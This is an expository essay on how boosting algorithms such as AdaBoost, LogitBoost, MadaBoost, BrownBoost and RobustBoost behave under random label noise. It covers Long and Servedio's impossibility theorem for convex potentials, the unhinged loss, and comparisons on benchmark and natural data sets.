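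1. **Balance the puller against the penalizers.** Fix γ and write ε for γα₁, so that p = −γε and q = (6 + 5γ)ε. At ε = 0, both scores are zero and 5Z(q) is below 2Z(p), because Z(0) is negative. As ε grows, q rises and 5Z(q) eventually becomes positive, while p falls and 2Z(p) can't increase. So there is some ε at which the two are equal, and both are still negative there.

2. **Choose γ to satisfy the other equation.** For each γ, take the ε from step 1 and set α₁ = ε/γ. When γ is close to zero, ε stays near a fixed positive number, so α₁ is huge and Z(α₁) is positive, while −6γZ(q) is close to zero. When γ is large, α₁ is close to zero and Z(α₁) is negative, while −6γZ(q) is positive. Since both sides change continuously with γ, they must be equal for some γ in between.

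3. **Check that the examples fit in the square.** At this γ, Z(q) is negative and Z(α₁) is positive. Since Z never decreases, q must be less than α₁, which means that (6 + 5γ)ε < ε/γ. This forces γ to be below 1/6, so every coordinate lies between −1 and 1.

4. **Use convexity.** The total penalty is a convex function of α₁ and α₂, so a point where both slopes are zero is a global minimum.

Step 4 means the booster cannot avoid this failure. The total penalty has no other local minimum where a better search might find a lower total and a better classifier. The booster already minimises the total penalty, and the resulting vote is wrong on half the examples.

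This argument needs the total potential to have a minimum, and on clean data, with a potential such as AdaBoost's, there is none. Doubling the weights of a perfect vote doubles every margin and lowers the total potential again. With noise, larger weights eventually raise the potential on the flipped copies by more than they lower it on the others, and Long and Servedio's 2021 paper proves that a minimum then always exists.

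### A benchmark with yes/no base classifiers

In this construction h₁ and h₂ output numbers such as 0.07, while many boosters use base classifiers that output only +1 or −1. Long and Servedio tested that case experimentally but didn't prove the theorem for it. Later work on noise-tolerant boosting has used their data set as a benchmark.

Each example has a random label y and 21 features, all equal to +1 or −1. Each feature serves as a base classifier. The features take their values according to the type of example:

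| Type | Number of examples | First 11 features | Last 10 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large-margin examples | 1,000 | All equal y | All equal y |
| Pullers | 1,000 | All equal y | All equal −y |
| Penalizers | 2,000 | 5 at random equal y, 6 equal −y | 6 at random equal y, 4 equal −y |

A simple majority vote over the 21 features is always right, by 21 to 0 on the large-margin examples and by 11 to 10 on the others. A booster favours the first 11 features because they are right on every large-margin example and every puller. But a vote that relies mainly on those features gets the penalizers wrong, since only 5 of the 11 agree with the label there.

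Long and Servedio generated 100 such data sets, flipped each label with probability 0.1, and ran three boosters for 100 rounds on each. The average training error was 33% for AdaBoost, 30% for LogitBoost and 27% for MadaBoost.

They don't say whether they counted errors against the flipped labels or the true ones. Training error normally means disagreement with the labels the booster was given, in which case the majority vote would have about 10% error. By the formula that relates clean and noisy error, the boosters' clean errors would then be roughly 29%, 25% and 21%. All three boosters did badly on a problem that a plain majority vote solves perfectly, and capping the weights helped only a little.

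Still, these errors are well short of the 50% in the theorem. Freund, who later used the same problem to test his own booster, looked at which examples LogitBoost misclassified. LogitBoost handled the large-margin examples and the pullers well, but the penalizers' scores were scattered more or less at random around zero, so it misclassified about half of them. Since penalizers make up half the data, this gives a clean error of about 25%.

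We can work out what would happen with unlimited data. The first 11 features are interchangeable, and so are the last 10, so the minimum gives the same weight a to each of the first 11 and the same weight b to each of the last 10. Every penalizer then has a margin of 2b − a with respect to its true label. At 10% noise, the minimum for each potential is:

| Potential | a | b | Penalizers' margin |
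|---|---|---|---|
| AdaBoost | 0.089 | 0.027 | −0.034 |
| LogitBoost | 0.187 | 0.078 | −0.031 |
| MadaBoost | 0.224 | 0.142 | +0.060 |

With unlimited data, minimising AdaBoost's or LogitBoost's potential would therefore give a clean error of 50%, as in the theorem. With 4,000 examples, the 21 weights also vary by chance, and these variations add up across the features. Together they can easily outweigh an average margin of −0.03, which would explain why many penalizers were classified correctly.

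On this benchmark, a perfect classifier minimises MadaBoost's potential. MadaBoost's 27% error must therefore come from the limited sample or from stopping after 100 rounds, so the benchmark is weaker evidence against MadaBoost than it appears from the error rates. This is consistent with the theorem, which implies that MadaBoost fails on some data set, but not necessarily this one.

### Limits of the result

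The most obvious remaining gap is that the proof has not been extended to yes/no base classifiers. Long and Servedio expected the main difficulty to be bounding how much the penalizers contribute to the total potential. In the four-example construction, both penalizers have the same score, while in the benchmark each penalizer has its own random pattern of features.

Long and Servedio also caution that the theorem doesn't apply directly to every booster as its inventors published it. Their proof covers a booster that always picks the steepest direction and then moves to the lowest point along it, but some of the original algorithms choose their step sizes differently. They still think the result strongly suggests that the originals are vulnerable too. I find this caveat less worrying for boosters that run for a long time, because the minimum of the potential doesn't depend on the step sizes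 used to reach it.

 The caveat matters more for boosters that stop after a few rounds.

The theorem rules out a guarantee that holds at a fixed noise rate for every γ. A booster might still tolerate any noise rate below some limit that depends on γ, and so cope with a little noise when the margin is large. On the four examples with γ = 0.06, the classifier that minimises AdaBoost's potential still labels every example correctly with 1% noise, but not with 10%.

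The result doesn't contradict earlier proofs that AdaBoost and similar boosters are consistent, meaning that their error approaches the lowest possible with enough data. Those proofs assume that weighted votes over the base classifiers can achieve a total potential about as low as any function could. That assumption fails with only h₁ and h₂. A function that could set each score separately would give all four examples their ideal score of 1.1, and so classify them all correctly. A weighted vote has to trade the examples off against one another, and a convex potential penalises a few errors with large margins more heavily than many errors with small ones. Mansour, Nock and Williamson (2023), in *Random Classification Noise does not defeat All Convex Potential Boosters*, conclude from this restriction that the weighted vote causes the failure, not the convex potential.

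## Do gentler convex losses, early stopping or limits on the votes help?

People have tried to protect boosters against wrong labels, while keeping the potential convex, by capping the example weights, stopping training early or limiting the size of the votes. All three methods help on some data, but Long and Servedio proved that none of them makes a booster noise-tolerant in the sense of their theorem.

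### LogitBoost and MadaBoost

*Non-Convex Boosting Overcomes Random Label Noise* (2014) describes a common belief that LogitBoost copes with noise better than AdaBoost, but adds that high noise levels still harm LogitBoost.

The reputation comes from the cap on LogitBoost's weights. The slope of its potential is −e^(−z)/(1 + e^(−z)) = −1/(1 + e^z), so the weight 1/(1 + e^z) never exceeds 1.

An example on which the vote is tied has a weight of 1 in AdaBoost and ½ in LogitBoost. A mislabelled example at a margin of −5 has 148 times the weight of a tied one in AdaBoost, but only about twice the weight in LogitBoost.

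Freund compared AdaBoost and LogitBoost on an artificial problem devised by David Mease and Abraham Wyner. Each example has 20 features drawn at random between 0 and 1, and its label depends on whether the first five add up to at least 2.5. Each base classifier compares one feature with a threshold. After training on 2,000 examples with 10% of the labels flipped, AdaBoost had a clean error of 11.5% and LogitBoost 7.1%. At 20% noise, the errors were 15.6% and 11.2%. LogitBoost improved on AdaBoost by more here than on the 21-feature benchmark, where its training error was only three points lower.

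The theorem still covers LogitBoost, because convexity ensures that a misclassified example always has at least as much weight as one with zero margin.

In the four-example construction, the flipped copy of the large-margin example therefore keeps pulling α₁ down, however large α₁ gets. The correctly labelled copy stops pushing α₁ up once its margin is large. The other three examples also push α₁ up, but only in proportion to γ, so if γ is small enough, their push is weaker than the flipped copy's pull.

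MadaBoost goes further, because its weights don't grow at all below a margin of zero. Long and Servedio loosely describe it as the least convex of the convex potential boosters. No convex potential can limit this growth further, because its weights can't fall as the margin becomes more negative. The theorem also applies to the potential of FilterBoost, a later algorithm that uses LogitBoost's weights.

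### How much does the cap help?

We can measure the benefit of the cap on the four examples by comparing AdaBoost's thresholds for γ, below which the minimum misclassifies both penalizers, with those of the other two boosters. A lower threshold means that the booster can handle harder data. Solving the two slope equations from the proof gives these values:

| Noise rate | AdaBoost | LogitBoost | MadaBoost |
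|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.034 | 0.0008 | 0.0004 |
| 1% | 0.050 | 0.0085 | 0.0043 |
| 10% | 0.074 | 0.057 | 0.037 |
| 40% | 0.083 | 0.082 | 0.075 |

When wrong labels are rare, the cap makes a large difference. At 1% noise and γ = 0.02, for example, the classifier that minimises AdaBoost's potential gets half of the examples wrong, while those that minimise LogitBoost's and MadaBoost's get them all right. The flipped copy of the large-margin example makes up 1% of that example's weight, and the cap prevents it from counting for more. In AdaBoost, the flipped copy's weight grows exponentially with α₁, so even a very rare error can keep α₁ small.

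The cap makes little difference at 40% noise. The labels are so unreliable that the ideal scores are close to zero, where none of the weights has grown much.

So LogitBoost deserves its reputation at low noise rates, at least on this data set. The theorem doesn't show this difference because γ can depend on the potential and the noise rate, and all three boosters fail when γ is small enough.

### Stopping early

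Early stopping helped XGBoost in the experiments by Eisenbürger and colleagues because it ended training before the trees learned the individual wrong labels. The four-example construction has nothing to memorise, but stopping early might still help by keeping the booster away from the bad minimum. With AdaBoost's potential, the vote classified every example correctly after one round but misclassified both penalizers after two.

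Long and Servedio rule this out as a general remedy by rotating the four examples around the origin. An example's score depends only on the lengths of the voting-weight vector and the example vector and the angle between them. Rotating all the examples therefore rotates the minimum with them, and every example keeps the same score at the minimum. Each example lies within distance 1 of the origin, so it stays inside the square.

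They choose the angle so that the minimum ends up on one of the coordinate axes. A single base classifier then reaches it. For AdaBoost's potential at 10% noise, with γ ≈ 0.0696, the two base classifiers give these outputs after the rotation:

| Example | First base classifier | Second base classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Large-margin example | 0.683 | 0.730 |
| Each of the two penalizers | −0.003 | 0.098 |
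| Puller | 0.302 | −0.187 |
| Total over all four | 0.98 | 0.74 |

All four examples start with the same weight, and random flips shrink both base classifiers' totals by the same factor. The booster therefore picks the first base classifier, which has the larger total. It then raises that classifier's voting weight to about 1.93, where the loss is lowest along that axis. This is also the global minimum, so further rounds change nothing. Both penalizers have a score of −0.006, so the error stays at 50%.

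Long and Servedio prove that the booster picks the bad direction first for every convex potential, once they have rotated the matching data set in this way. A perfect vote still exists, with weights of 0.683 and 0.730 on the two base classifiers. Its normalised margin is 0.049 instead of 0.070, because the voting weights now add up to more. (The paper says that the margin stays at γ, which seems to be a slip, but the theorem only needs it to be positive.)

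Rotating the data in this way requires base classifiers with graded outputs, so it doesn't work with yes/no ones. But stopping after one round wouldn't solve the 21-feature benchmark either. The booster would start with one of the first 11 features, and each of these is wrong on 6 out of 11 penalizers on average, which gives a clean error of about 27%.

Early stopping is still a reasonable defence in practice against overfitting to individual labels, but it can't help if the base classifier that looks best at the start is the wrong one to choose.

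### Limiting the votes

Another common safeguard is L1 regularisation, which here caps the sum of the absolute voting weights at some number C. This limits the scores, so no flipped example can end up with a very negative margin.

Long and Servedio consider a booster that minimises the total potential under such a bound, with C fixed before it sees any data. They prove that for every convex potential, every noise rate below one half and every C, there is a data set that some vote classifies perfectly but on which this booster's clean error is arbitrarily close to 50%.

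This time the construction needs only two examples, both with the true label +1. The first is at (2γ, −γ) and has weight 1 + δ, where δ is a small positive number. The second is at (−γ, 2γ) and has weight 1. Equal votes for the two base classifiers classify both examples correctly.

If γ is tiny, the bound keeps all the scores close to zero, where any convex potential looks almost like a straight line. An example with score s then has an expected penalty of about

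φ(0) + (1 − 2η)φ′(0)s.

Since φ′(0) is negative, lowering the total penalty is the same as raising the weighted sum of the scores, which is

(1 + δ)γ(2α₁ − α₂) + γ(2α₂ − α₁) = γ[(1 + 2δ)α₁ + (1 − δ)α₂].

A unit of voting weight lowers the loss more on h₁ than on h₂, so the booster puts all of C on h₁. The second example then has a score of −γC and is misclassified. With δ = 0.1, the clean error is 1/2.1, or about 48%.

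Long and Servedio explain that the curvature of the potential is useful because it makes correcting a mistake worth more than enlarging a margin that is already positive. Bounding the votes reduces the damage from flipped examples by flattening the potential, but this also removes most of the incentive to correct mistakes.

I would read this result differently from the theorem about early stopping, because the noise doesn't cause the failure here. The factor 1 − 2η is the same for both base classifiers, so the booster would make the same choice if all the labels were correct. It fails because the bound C is too small for the data. Without the bound, it could give both examples their ideal score and classify them correctly at any noise rate below one half. For AdaBoost's potential at 10% noise, with γ = 0.01 and δ = 0.1, the booster fails if C is below about 7.5 and gets both examples right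 if C is larger.

People usually choose C by trying several values and checking the error on held-out data. Long and Servedio leave open whether a bound adapted to the data in this way could give noise tolerance, though they suspect it couldn't.

The rotated four examples from the early-stopping argument support these claims, but only for AdaBoost's potential at 10% noise. All the way from zero to the minimum, the potential falls faster along the first base classifier than along the second. A booster with a bound below 1.93 therefore puts all the weight it allows on the first base classifier, and one with a larger bound reaches the bad minimum. Both penalizers are on the wrong side for every positive C, so no choice of C helps.

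### A straight-line loss

van Rooyen and colleagues took a different route and looked for a convex loss that falls outside the theorem. They proposed the straight line φ(z) = 1 − z and called it the unhinged loss, because it is the hinge loss without the bend that stops it at zero. It escapes the theorem by falling below zero as the margin grows, which lets a large gain on the correctly labelled copies of an example make up for a large penalty on the flipped ones.

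To see why random flips don't affect it, suppose that φ(s) + φ(−s) equals the same constant K for every score s. The expected penalty under noise is then

(1 − η)φ(s) + η(K − φ(s)) = (1 − 2η)φ(s) + ηK.

Noise shrinks every penalty by the same factor and adds the same constant, so it can't change which vote has the lowest total. Counting errors also has this property, with K = 1, which gives the formula relating noisy error to clean error. For the unhinged loss, K = 2.

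The only convex losses with this property are straight lines. If φ is convex and φ(s) = K − φ(−s), the right-hand side is concave, so φ must be both convex and concave. Naresh Manwani and P. S. Sastry had already shown that the condition is sufficient for robustness. Van Rooyen and colleagues proved that it is also necessary for a stronger kind of robustness, in which noise leaves the ranking of all classifiers, including randomised ones, unchanged.

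The unhinged loss has no minimum if votes can grow without limit, so it is minimised with a bound on the length of the voting-weight vector (the square root of the sum of the squared weights). The best weight vector then points in the same direction as the average of y·x over the examples. With unlimited data, random label flips multiply this average by 1 − 2η, which shortens it without changing its direction, so the classifier is exactly the same with and without noise.

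On Long and Servedio's four examples, the average points in the direction (1 + 3γ, 3γ). This gives each penalizer a score proportional to γ(1 + 3γ − 3γ) = γ, which is positive. The unhinged loss therefore classifies all four examples correctly for every γ and every noise rate below one half.

Van Rooyen and colleagues also tested it on random samples of 800 noisy examples from this construction, and it made no errors with up to 40% of the labels flipped. Logistic regression, which minimises LogitBoost's potential, averaged 24% error at 10% noise. They give γ as ½ for this experiment, but the thresholds above imply that logistic regression should succeed at that value, so they probably used a smaller one.

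Their results also apply to ordinary convex potentials with a strict enough bound on the length of the voting-weight vector. All the scores are then close to zero, where the potential is nearly a straight line, so the best voting-weight vector points in almost the same direction as for the unhinged loss. Long and Servedio use the same near-linearity to show that a bound on the sum of the votes can fail. A bound on length works differently because it spreads the votes instead of putting them all on one base classifier. On the two-example data set with δ = 0.1, it gives votes in the ratio 1.2 to 0.9, which classifies both examples correctly.

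Research on neural networks still draws on the unhinged loss, for example in *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks* (2026).

### Robust but inaccurate

Robustness here means that the clean error is the same whether or not the training labels were flipped, so a classifier that performs badly on clean data can still be robust.

Long and Servedio made this point in their reply, *The perils of being unhinged*. They accept the positive result: for votes of bounded length, minimising the unhinged loss on noisy data gives the same classifier as on clean data. They then give a data set on which that classifier has an error of 50% without any noise. All the examples have the label +1:

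| Position | Share of the data |
|---|---|
| (1, 0) | ¼ |
| (γ, √(1 − γ²)) | ¼ |
| (γ, −2γ) | ½ |

The first coordinate alone classifies everything correctly, with a margin of γ. But the second example lies far up the vertical axis and pulls the average upwards. At γ = 0.05, the average is (0.288, 0.200), which gives the third example a score of 0.05 × (0.288 − 0.400), or about −0.006. Long and Servedio show that this score is negative for every γ below 0.0901. AdaBoost handles such data well when the labels are clean.

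Van Rooyen and colleagues knew about this weakness, and their appendix gives a noise-free example in which the unhinged loss misclassifies one of three points. They suggest using richer features, or bounding the score of every training example instead of the length of the voting-weight vector. They also show that the squared loss (1 − z)², which is robust in the same sense, fails on the original four examples even without noise if γ is below 1/12. A loss can be robust to noise without being accurate, and the two papers don't disagree about the mathematics.

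On the 21-feature benchmark, the unhinged loss misclassifies every penalizer, for an error of 50%, even with clean labels and unlimited data. Averaging y·x over the examples gives each of the first 11 features a vote of about 0.45 and each of the last 10 a vote of 0.10, so a penalizer's margin is 2 × 0.10 − 0.45, or −0.25. AdaBoost and LogitBoost had much lower error even with 10% of the labels flipped.

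Results on natural data vary. The table shows the average error over 125 trials in two of the comparisons by van Rooyen and colleagues. One task was to tell handwritten zeros from sevens, and the other, called Splice, was to classify DNA sequences.

| Labels flipped | Digits, logistic | Digits, unhinged | Splice, logistic | Splice, unhinged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 4% | 19% |
| 10% | 5% | 0% | 5% | 19% |
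| 20% | 9% | 0% | 8% | 19% |
| 30% | 17% | 1% | 14% | 19% |
| 40% | 31% | 2% | 28% | 22% |

The unhinged loss works very well on the digits. On Splice, its error barely changes as noise is added, but it starts at 19%, and always predicting the more common class would give 24%. Logistic regression is better there until somewhere between 30% and 40% of the labels are wrong. On a third data set, about housing, the unhinged loss has a misleadingly low error. The error stays at about 5% with up to 30% of the labels flipped, but only about 7% of the examples are positive, and the loss ranks a random positive example below a random negative one 69% of the time.

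The straight line has a more basic drawback for boosting, because its slope is the same everywhere and so every example keeps the same weight however badly the vote misclassifies it. Long and Servedio point out that a weak learner could then return the same base classifier in every round, and the final vote would be no better than that one classifier. The loss is immune to random flips because it never gives misclassified examples more weight, but boosting needs that extra weight to turn weak classifiers into a strong one.

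## How do BrownBoost and RobustBoost give up on examples, and does it work?

Under a convex potential, an example never loses weight when the vote moves further against it. Freund's boost-by-majority, BrownBoost and RobustBoost instead lower an example's weight once the vote is so far against it that the remaining rounds are unlikely to change the outcome. The vote tends to move steadily against mislabelled examples, so they should lose their influence before training ends. The three boosters' potentials aren't convex, so Long and Servedio's theorem doesn't apply to them.

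### Boost-by-majority

Freund (1990) presented boost-by-majority, the oldest of the three algorithms, in *Boosting a Weak Learning Algorithm by Majority*, five years before AdaBoost. Schapire recounts that Freund derived it from a "majority-vote game" between the booster and the weak learner.

The user must choose the number of rounds T and the weak learner's advantage γ in advance. Every base classifier gets one vote, so an example's margin is the number of base classifiers that got it right minus the number that got it wrong.

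The potential of an example is its chance of ending up misclassified if each remaining base classifier gets it right with probability ½ + γ, independently of the others. The booster computes this backwards from the last round. After round T, the potential is 1 if the margin is zero or negative and 0 if it is positive. For earlier rounds,

φₜ₋₁(z) = (½ + γ)·φₜ(z + 1) + (½ − γ)·φₜ(z − 1),

where φₜ(z) is the potential at margin z after t rounds. The weight of an example in round t is φₜ(z − 1) − φₜ(z + 1), the difference that this round's vote makes to its prospects.

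Real base classifiers don't make their mistakes at random, but *Boosting* (Hsu, 2020) proves that the total potential still can't rise from one round to the next if every base classifier has a weighted error of at most ½ − γ. The initial potential therefore limits the share of training examples that the final vote can get wrong.

### A case with three rounds

Take T = 3 and γ = 0.2, so each base classifier has a weighted error of at most 0.3.

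After round 3, the potential is 1 at margins −3 and −1 and 0 at margins 1 and 3.

After round 2, an example at margin 2 is safe and has potential 0, while one at margin −2 is lost and has potential 1. A tied example depends on the last vote, so its potential is 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.3.

After round 1, an example at margin 1 has potential 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, and one at margin −1 has potential 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.51.

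Before round 1, every example has potential 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.51 = 0.216. The final vote therefore misclassifies at most 21.6% of the training examples. The corresponding bound for AdaBoost after three rounds is 77%.

The differences between these potentials give the weights:

| Margin before the round | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | | | 0 |
| 1 | | 0.3 | |
| 0 | 0.42 | | 1 |
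| −1 | | 0.7 | |
| −2 | | | 0 |

In round 2, boost-by-majority, like AdaBoost, gives more weight to the examples that the first base classifier got wrong. In round 3, it puts all the weight on the tied examples. An example that both earlier classifiers got wrong gets no weight, because one more correct vote would still leave its vote total at −1. AdaBoost would give that example the largest weight.

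With more rounds, the change is gradual. Suppose that T = 101 and γ = 0.1, and that an example has a margin of −10. Halfway through, in round 51, it has nearly three times the weight of a tied example, because there are still enough rounds left for its margin to become positive. In round 91, an example with the same margin has only 3% of the weight of a tied one, because its current vote matters only if all ten later votes are right.

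Freund showed that, in general, no boosting algorithm can achieve the same guarantee with fewer base classifiers than boost-by-majority. With 1,000 examples and an advantage of 0.1 over random guessing, boost-by-majority needs about 235 rounds to guarantee that no training errors remain, while the standard bound for AdaBoost requires 346. Lost examples were originally abandoned for the sake of this efficiency, because weight placed on them is wasted.

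### BrownBoost

Boost by majority needs to be given γ, which people rarely know in advance, and it underuses good base classifiers by giving every one the same vote. Freund (2001), in *An Adaptive Version of the Boost by Majority Algorithm*, removed both restrictions. He let the number of rounds grow without limit while each round's contribution shrank towards zero. The margin of an example then behaves like a particle in Brownian motion, which gave BrownBoost its name. A good base classifier can stay useful for many of these tiny rounds in a row, and their contributions add up to a larger vote.

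BrownBoost keeps a clock that is separate from the number of rounds. McDonald, Hand and Eckley, in *An Empirical Comparison of Three Boosting Algorithms on Real Data Sets*, describe a version in which the clock starts at a value c and counts down to zero. When the remaining time is s, an example at margin z has the weight

e^(−(z + s)²/c).

The weight function is a bell curve with its peak at z = −s. Early in training, the examples with z well below zero get the most weight. As the remaining time s shrinks, the peak moves towards zero, and examples whose z is still far below zero lose their weight.

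The user sets c by choosing a target error ε, the share of training examples that BrownBoost may give up on. A target of 10% gives c ≈ 1.35. The table shows an example's weight at this setting, relative to that of a tied example. The AdaBoost column gives e^(−2z), AdaBoost's weight on the scale that BrownBoost uses for its votes.

| Margin | AdaBoost | BrownBoost, 90% of time left | 50% left | 10% left |
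|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.68 | 3.9 | 2.4 | 1.4 | 0.82 |
| −1.35 | 15 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.34 |
| −2.71 | 224 | 0.58 | 0.07 | 0.008 |

### The two equations

In each round BrownBoost receives a base classifier h and has to work out its voting weight α and the amount of time to take off the clock. It finds them by solving two equations together:

1. Under the new weights, h has no correlation with the labels. AdaBoost imposes the same condition when it chooses α.
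2. The total potential is the same after the round as before it.

The potential here is 1 − erf((z + s)/√c), where erf is the error function, an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to 1. Adding a useful vote raises the margins on the whole and so lowers the total potential. Taking time off the clock raises it again. Along the way, the clock runs at a rate of

dt/dα = the weighted correlation between h and the labels.

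A base classifier uses up more time the more strongly it still correlates with the labels, and almost none if the correlation is close to zero.

Suppose the target error is 10% and the first base classifier has an error of 30%. Solving the two equations gives the classifier a vote of 0.219 and reduces the remaining time by 0.045, about 3% of the total. AdaBoost's vote on the same scale would be 0.212.

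The second equation also accounts for the target error, ε. At the start all margins are zero and s = c, so every example has a potential of 1 − erf(√c). BrownBoost chooses c to make this equal to ε. If the clock reaches zero, the average potential is still ε. Every misclassified example then has a potential of at least 1, so BrownBoost has misclassified at most a fraction ε of the training examples, judged by the labels it was given.

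A target of zero gives back AdaBoost. To see this, write t for the time already used, so that s = c − t, and multiply out the exponent of the weight:

−(z + c − t)²/c = −c − 2(z − t) − (z − t)²/c.

As ε approaches zero, c grows without limit and the last term vanishes. The terms −c and 2t are the same for every example and cancel when the weights are rescaled, leaving e^(−2z). These are AdaBoost's weights with every vote halved, and halving all the votes changes no predictions. AdaBoost is therefore the limiting case of BrownBoost in which it gives up on no examples.

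### What RobustBoost changes

BrownBoost is designed to classify most of the training examples correctly, even if only by a small margin. On clean data, though, larger normalised margins tend to go with lower error on new examples. Freund therefore gave RobustBoost a goal margin θ, so that it would try to limit the share of examples with a margin below θ, not just the share that is misclassified.

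This goal means nothing if the booster can reach it by doubling all its votes. Freund first tried to keep the sum of the absolute voting weights bounded, but found this difficult, so he limited the variance of the scores instead. In each round, RobustBoost shrinks all the existing votes slightly before it adds the new one:

new margin = old margin × e^(−Δt) + α·y·h(x),

where Δt is the time that the round takes. The clock runs from 0 to 1, so by the end the earliest votes have shrunk to about 37% of their original size.

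RobustBoost's potential is also S-shaped, and it becomes steeper during training until it is almost a step at θ. With a target error of 14%, the margin at which example weights peak moves from about −1.9 at the start of training to θ at the end. The two equations are otherwise the same as BrownBoost's.

### Results on the 21-feature benchmark

Freund tested RobustBoost on Long and Servedio's benchmark, where a plain majority vote of the yes/no base classifiers is always right. He used ten data sets of 800 examples, flipped 10% of the labels and trained each booster for up to 300 rounds. The table gives the average error on the training examples.

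| | AdaBoost | LogitBoost | RobustBoost, θ = 0 | RobustBoost, θ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy error | 28.1% | 26.6% | 13.2% | 10.0% |
| Clean error | 24.3% | 22.6% | 5.5% | 0.9% |

With θ = 0.2, RobustBoost predicted the true label for more than 99% of the examples, although 10% of its training labels were wrong.

The distribution of scores suggests why. In LogitBoost, the mislabelled large-margin examples, which cause the failure in Long and Servedio's proof, keep a weight close to 1 and hold the vote near the first 11 features. After 100 rounds of RobustBoost, the large-margin examples have almost no weight, whether their labels are right or wrong. The vote then depends on the pullers and the penalizers, and the mislabelled pullers also have less influence than they do in LogitBoost. By round 200, many of the penalizers are classified correctly.

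RobustBoost also did best on Mease and Wyner's problem. Its clean error was 4.3% at 10% noise and 6.5% at 20%, about 40% lower than LogitBoost's. The ranking was the same in all 15 repetitions. About a tenth of the test examples had scores with absolute value below θ. On the others, the clean error was 0.9% at 10% noise and 2.4% at 20%, so a large absolute score was a good sign that the prediction was right.

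Sunsern Cheamanunkul, Evan Ettinger and Freund later extended the comparison in *Non-Convex Boosting Overcomes Random Label Noise*. They trained on 1,600 examples for 200 rounds and measured the clean error on new examples. They also tried an easier version of the benchmark, in which the majority vote wins by at least 13 to 8 instead of 11 to 10.

| Version | Labels flipped | AdaBoost | LogitBoost | BrownBoost | RobustBoost |
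|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10% | 23% | 22% | 0% | 1% |
| Original | 20% | 23% | 23% | 3% | 5% |
| Original | 30% | 24% | 24% | 9% | 12% |
| Easier | 10% | 2% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Easier | 20% | 6% | 4% | 2% | 1% |
| Easier | 30% | 12% | 11% | 4% | 3% |

BrownBoost does as well as RobustBoost here, with the goal margin set to zero for both, so most of the benefit seems to come from giving up on examples rather than from RobustBoost's other changes. Their advantage over LogitBoost is very large on the original version and disappears on the easier one at 10% noise. Long and Servedio built the original version to defeat convex potentials, so the gain there is weak evidence of how much anyone would gain on ordinary data.

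### Results on natural data

The same paper covers two natural data sets. Satimage consists of satellite image data, and the other set contains 10,000 images of faces and 20,000 images of other things. The measure is the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that the booster gives a random positive example a higher score than a random negative one. On Satimage, the results were:

| Training examples | Labels flipped | AdaBoost | LogitBoost | BrownBoost | RobustBoost |
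|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,504 | 0% | 98.30% | 98.32% | 97.70% | 97.57% |
| 4,504 | 20% | 96.79% | 96.99% | 97.49% | 97.15% |
| 1,126 | 0% | 97.64% | 97.20% | 97.70% | 97.29% |
| 1,126 | 20% | 94.59% | 94.21% | 96.07% | 96.56% |

Noise harms the two non-convex boosters less than it harms AdaBoost. With 4,504 examples, AdaBoost drops 1.5 percentage points and BrownBoost only 0.2. But BrownBoost does worse than AdaBoost without noise, so with noise it is just 0.7 points ahead. The gain is largest on the small noisy training set, where RobustBoost leads AdaBoost by two points.

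The four boosters perform almost equally on the face images, scoring between 99.91% and 99.95% with 20% noise and 21,000 training examples. The noise in this test also differed from the theorem's, because only the images without faces had their labels flipped.

Cheamanunkul, Ettinger and Freund write that both non-convex boosters beat LogitBoost significantly in every setting, but in their own results LogitBoost is ahead by more than half a point on the larger clean Satimage set.

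An independent comparison from 2003 is less favourable to BrownBoost. McDonald and colleagues trained AdaBoost, LogitBoost and BrownBoost on four data sets after giving 20% of the examples a wrong label. The base classifiers were decision stumps, which test a single feature. The average test errors were:

| Data set | AdaBoost | LogitBoost | BrownBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wisconsin (breast cancer) | 23.8% | 23.8% | 23.0% |
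| Credit | 31.6% | 28.1% | 28.9% |
| Wine | 28.7% | 25.6% | 25.5% |
| Balance | 33.7% | 24.7% | 28.0% |

BrownBoost beat AdaBoost on all four data sets. LogitBoost performed about as well as BrownBoost on three of them and clearly better on the fourth, Balance, which surprised McDonald and colleagues.

These errors probably look high because the test labels were noisy too. AdaBoost's error on Wisconsin was 4.8% without added noise, and even a perfect classifier would disagree with 20% of the noisy labels. If the test labels were noisy, the formula for noisy error gives clean errors on Wisconsin of about 6% for AdaBoost and LogitBoost and 5% for BrownBoost. On Credit, it gives about 19% for AdaBoost, 14% for LogitBoost and 15% for BrownBoost.

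The comparison wasn't quite even. McDonald and colleagues stopped LogitBoost after at most 20 rounds but let AdaBoost run for up to 100, so early stopping may account for some of LogitBoost's success. They also gave BrownBoost an advantage by setting its clock using the true noise rate, which nobody would know in practice.

BrownBoost is still available in software. UXL Foundation's *BrownBoost Classifier*, a documentation page for a machine learning library, describes it as more robust to noisy data than other boosters. The evidence supports this claim when BrownBoost is compared with AdaBoost, but the results against LogitBoost on natural data are too mixed to support it for boosters in general.

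### Setting the target error

The target error matters a lot. In the 2014 experiments, Freund and his co-authors trained both boosters on the benchmark with target errors two percentage points below and above the noise rate. The table gives the clean error on the training examples.

| Noise rate | BrownBoost, target below | RobustBoost, target below | BrownBoost, target above | RobustBoost, target above |
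|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40% | 40% | 14% | 0% |
| 20% | 34% | 34% | 0% | 0% |
| 30% | 28% | 28% | 0% | 0% |

With the target just below the noise rate, both boosters did worse than AdaBoost. This follows from how the clock works. The version of BrownBoost in these experiments uses an exact step as its final potential, so it can finish only if its training error equals the target. But when 10% of the labels are wrong, even a perfect vote has a training error of about 10%. Reaching a target of 8% therefore requires fitting some of the flipped labels, and a vote based on 21 features can't fit many of them. The booster runs out of useful base classifiers, and the clock slows almost to a stop. It got no further than 0.27 in any of these runs, on a scale where 1 is the finish.

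If the target is too high, the clock reaches the end after only a few rounds, before the vote has become accurate.

The target can be chosen without knowing the noise rate. In 2009, Freund looked for the smallest target at which RobustBoost finished in a reasonable number of rounds, which was 14% on the benchmark with 10% noise. Another way is to try several targets and compare the errors on held-out data. This works even if the held-out labels are noisy, because random flips don't change the ranking of classifiers. Both methods require many training runs.

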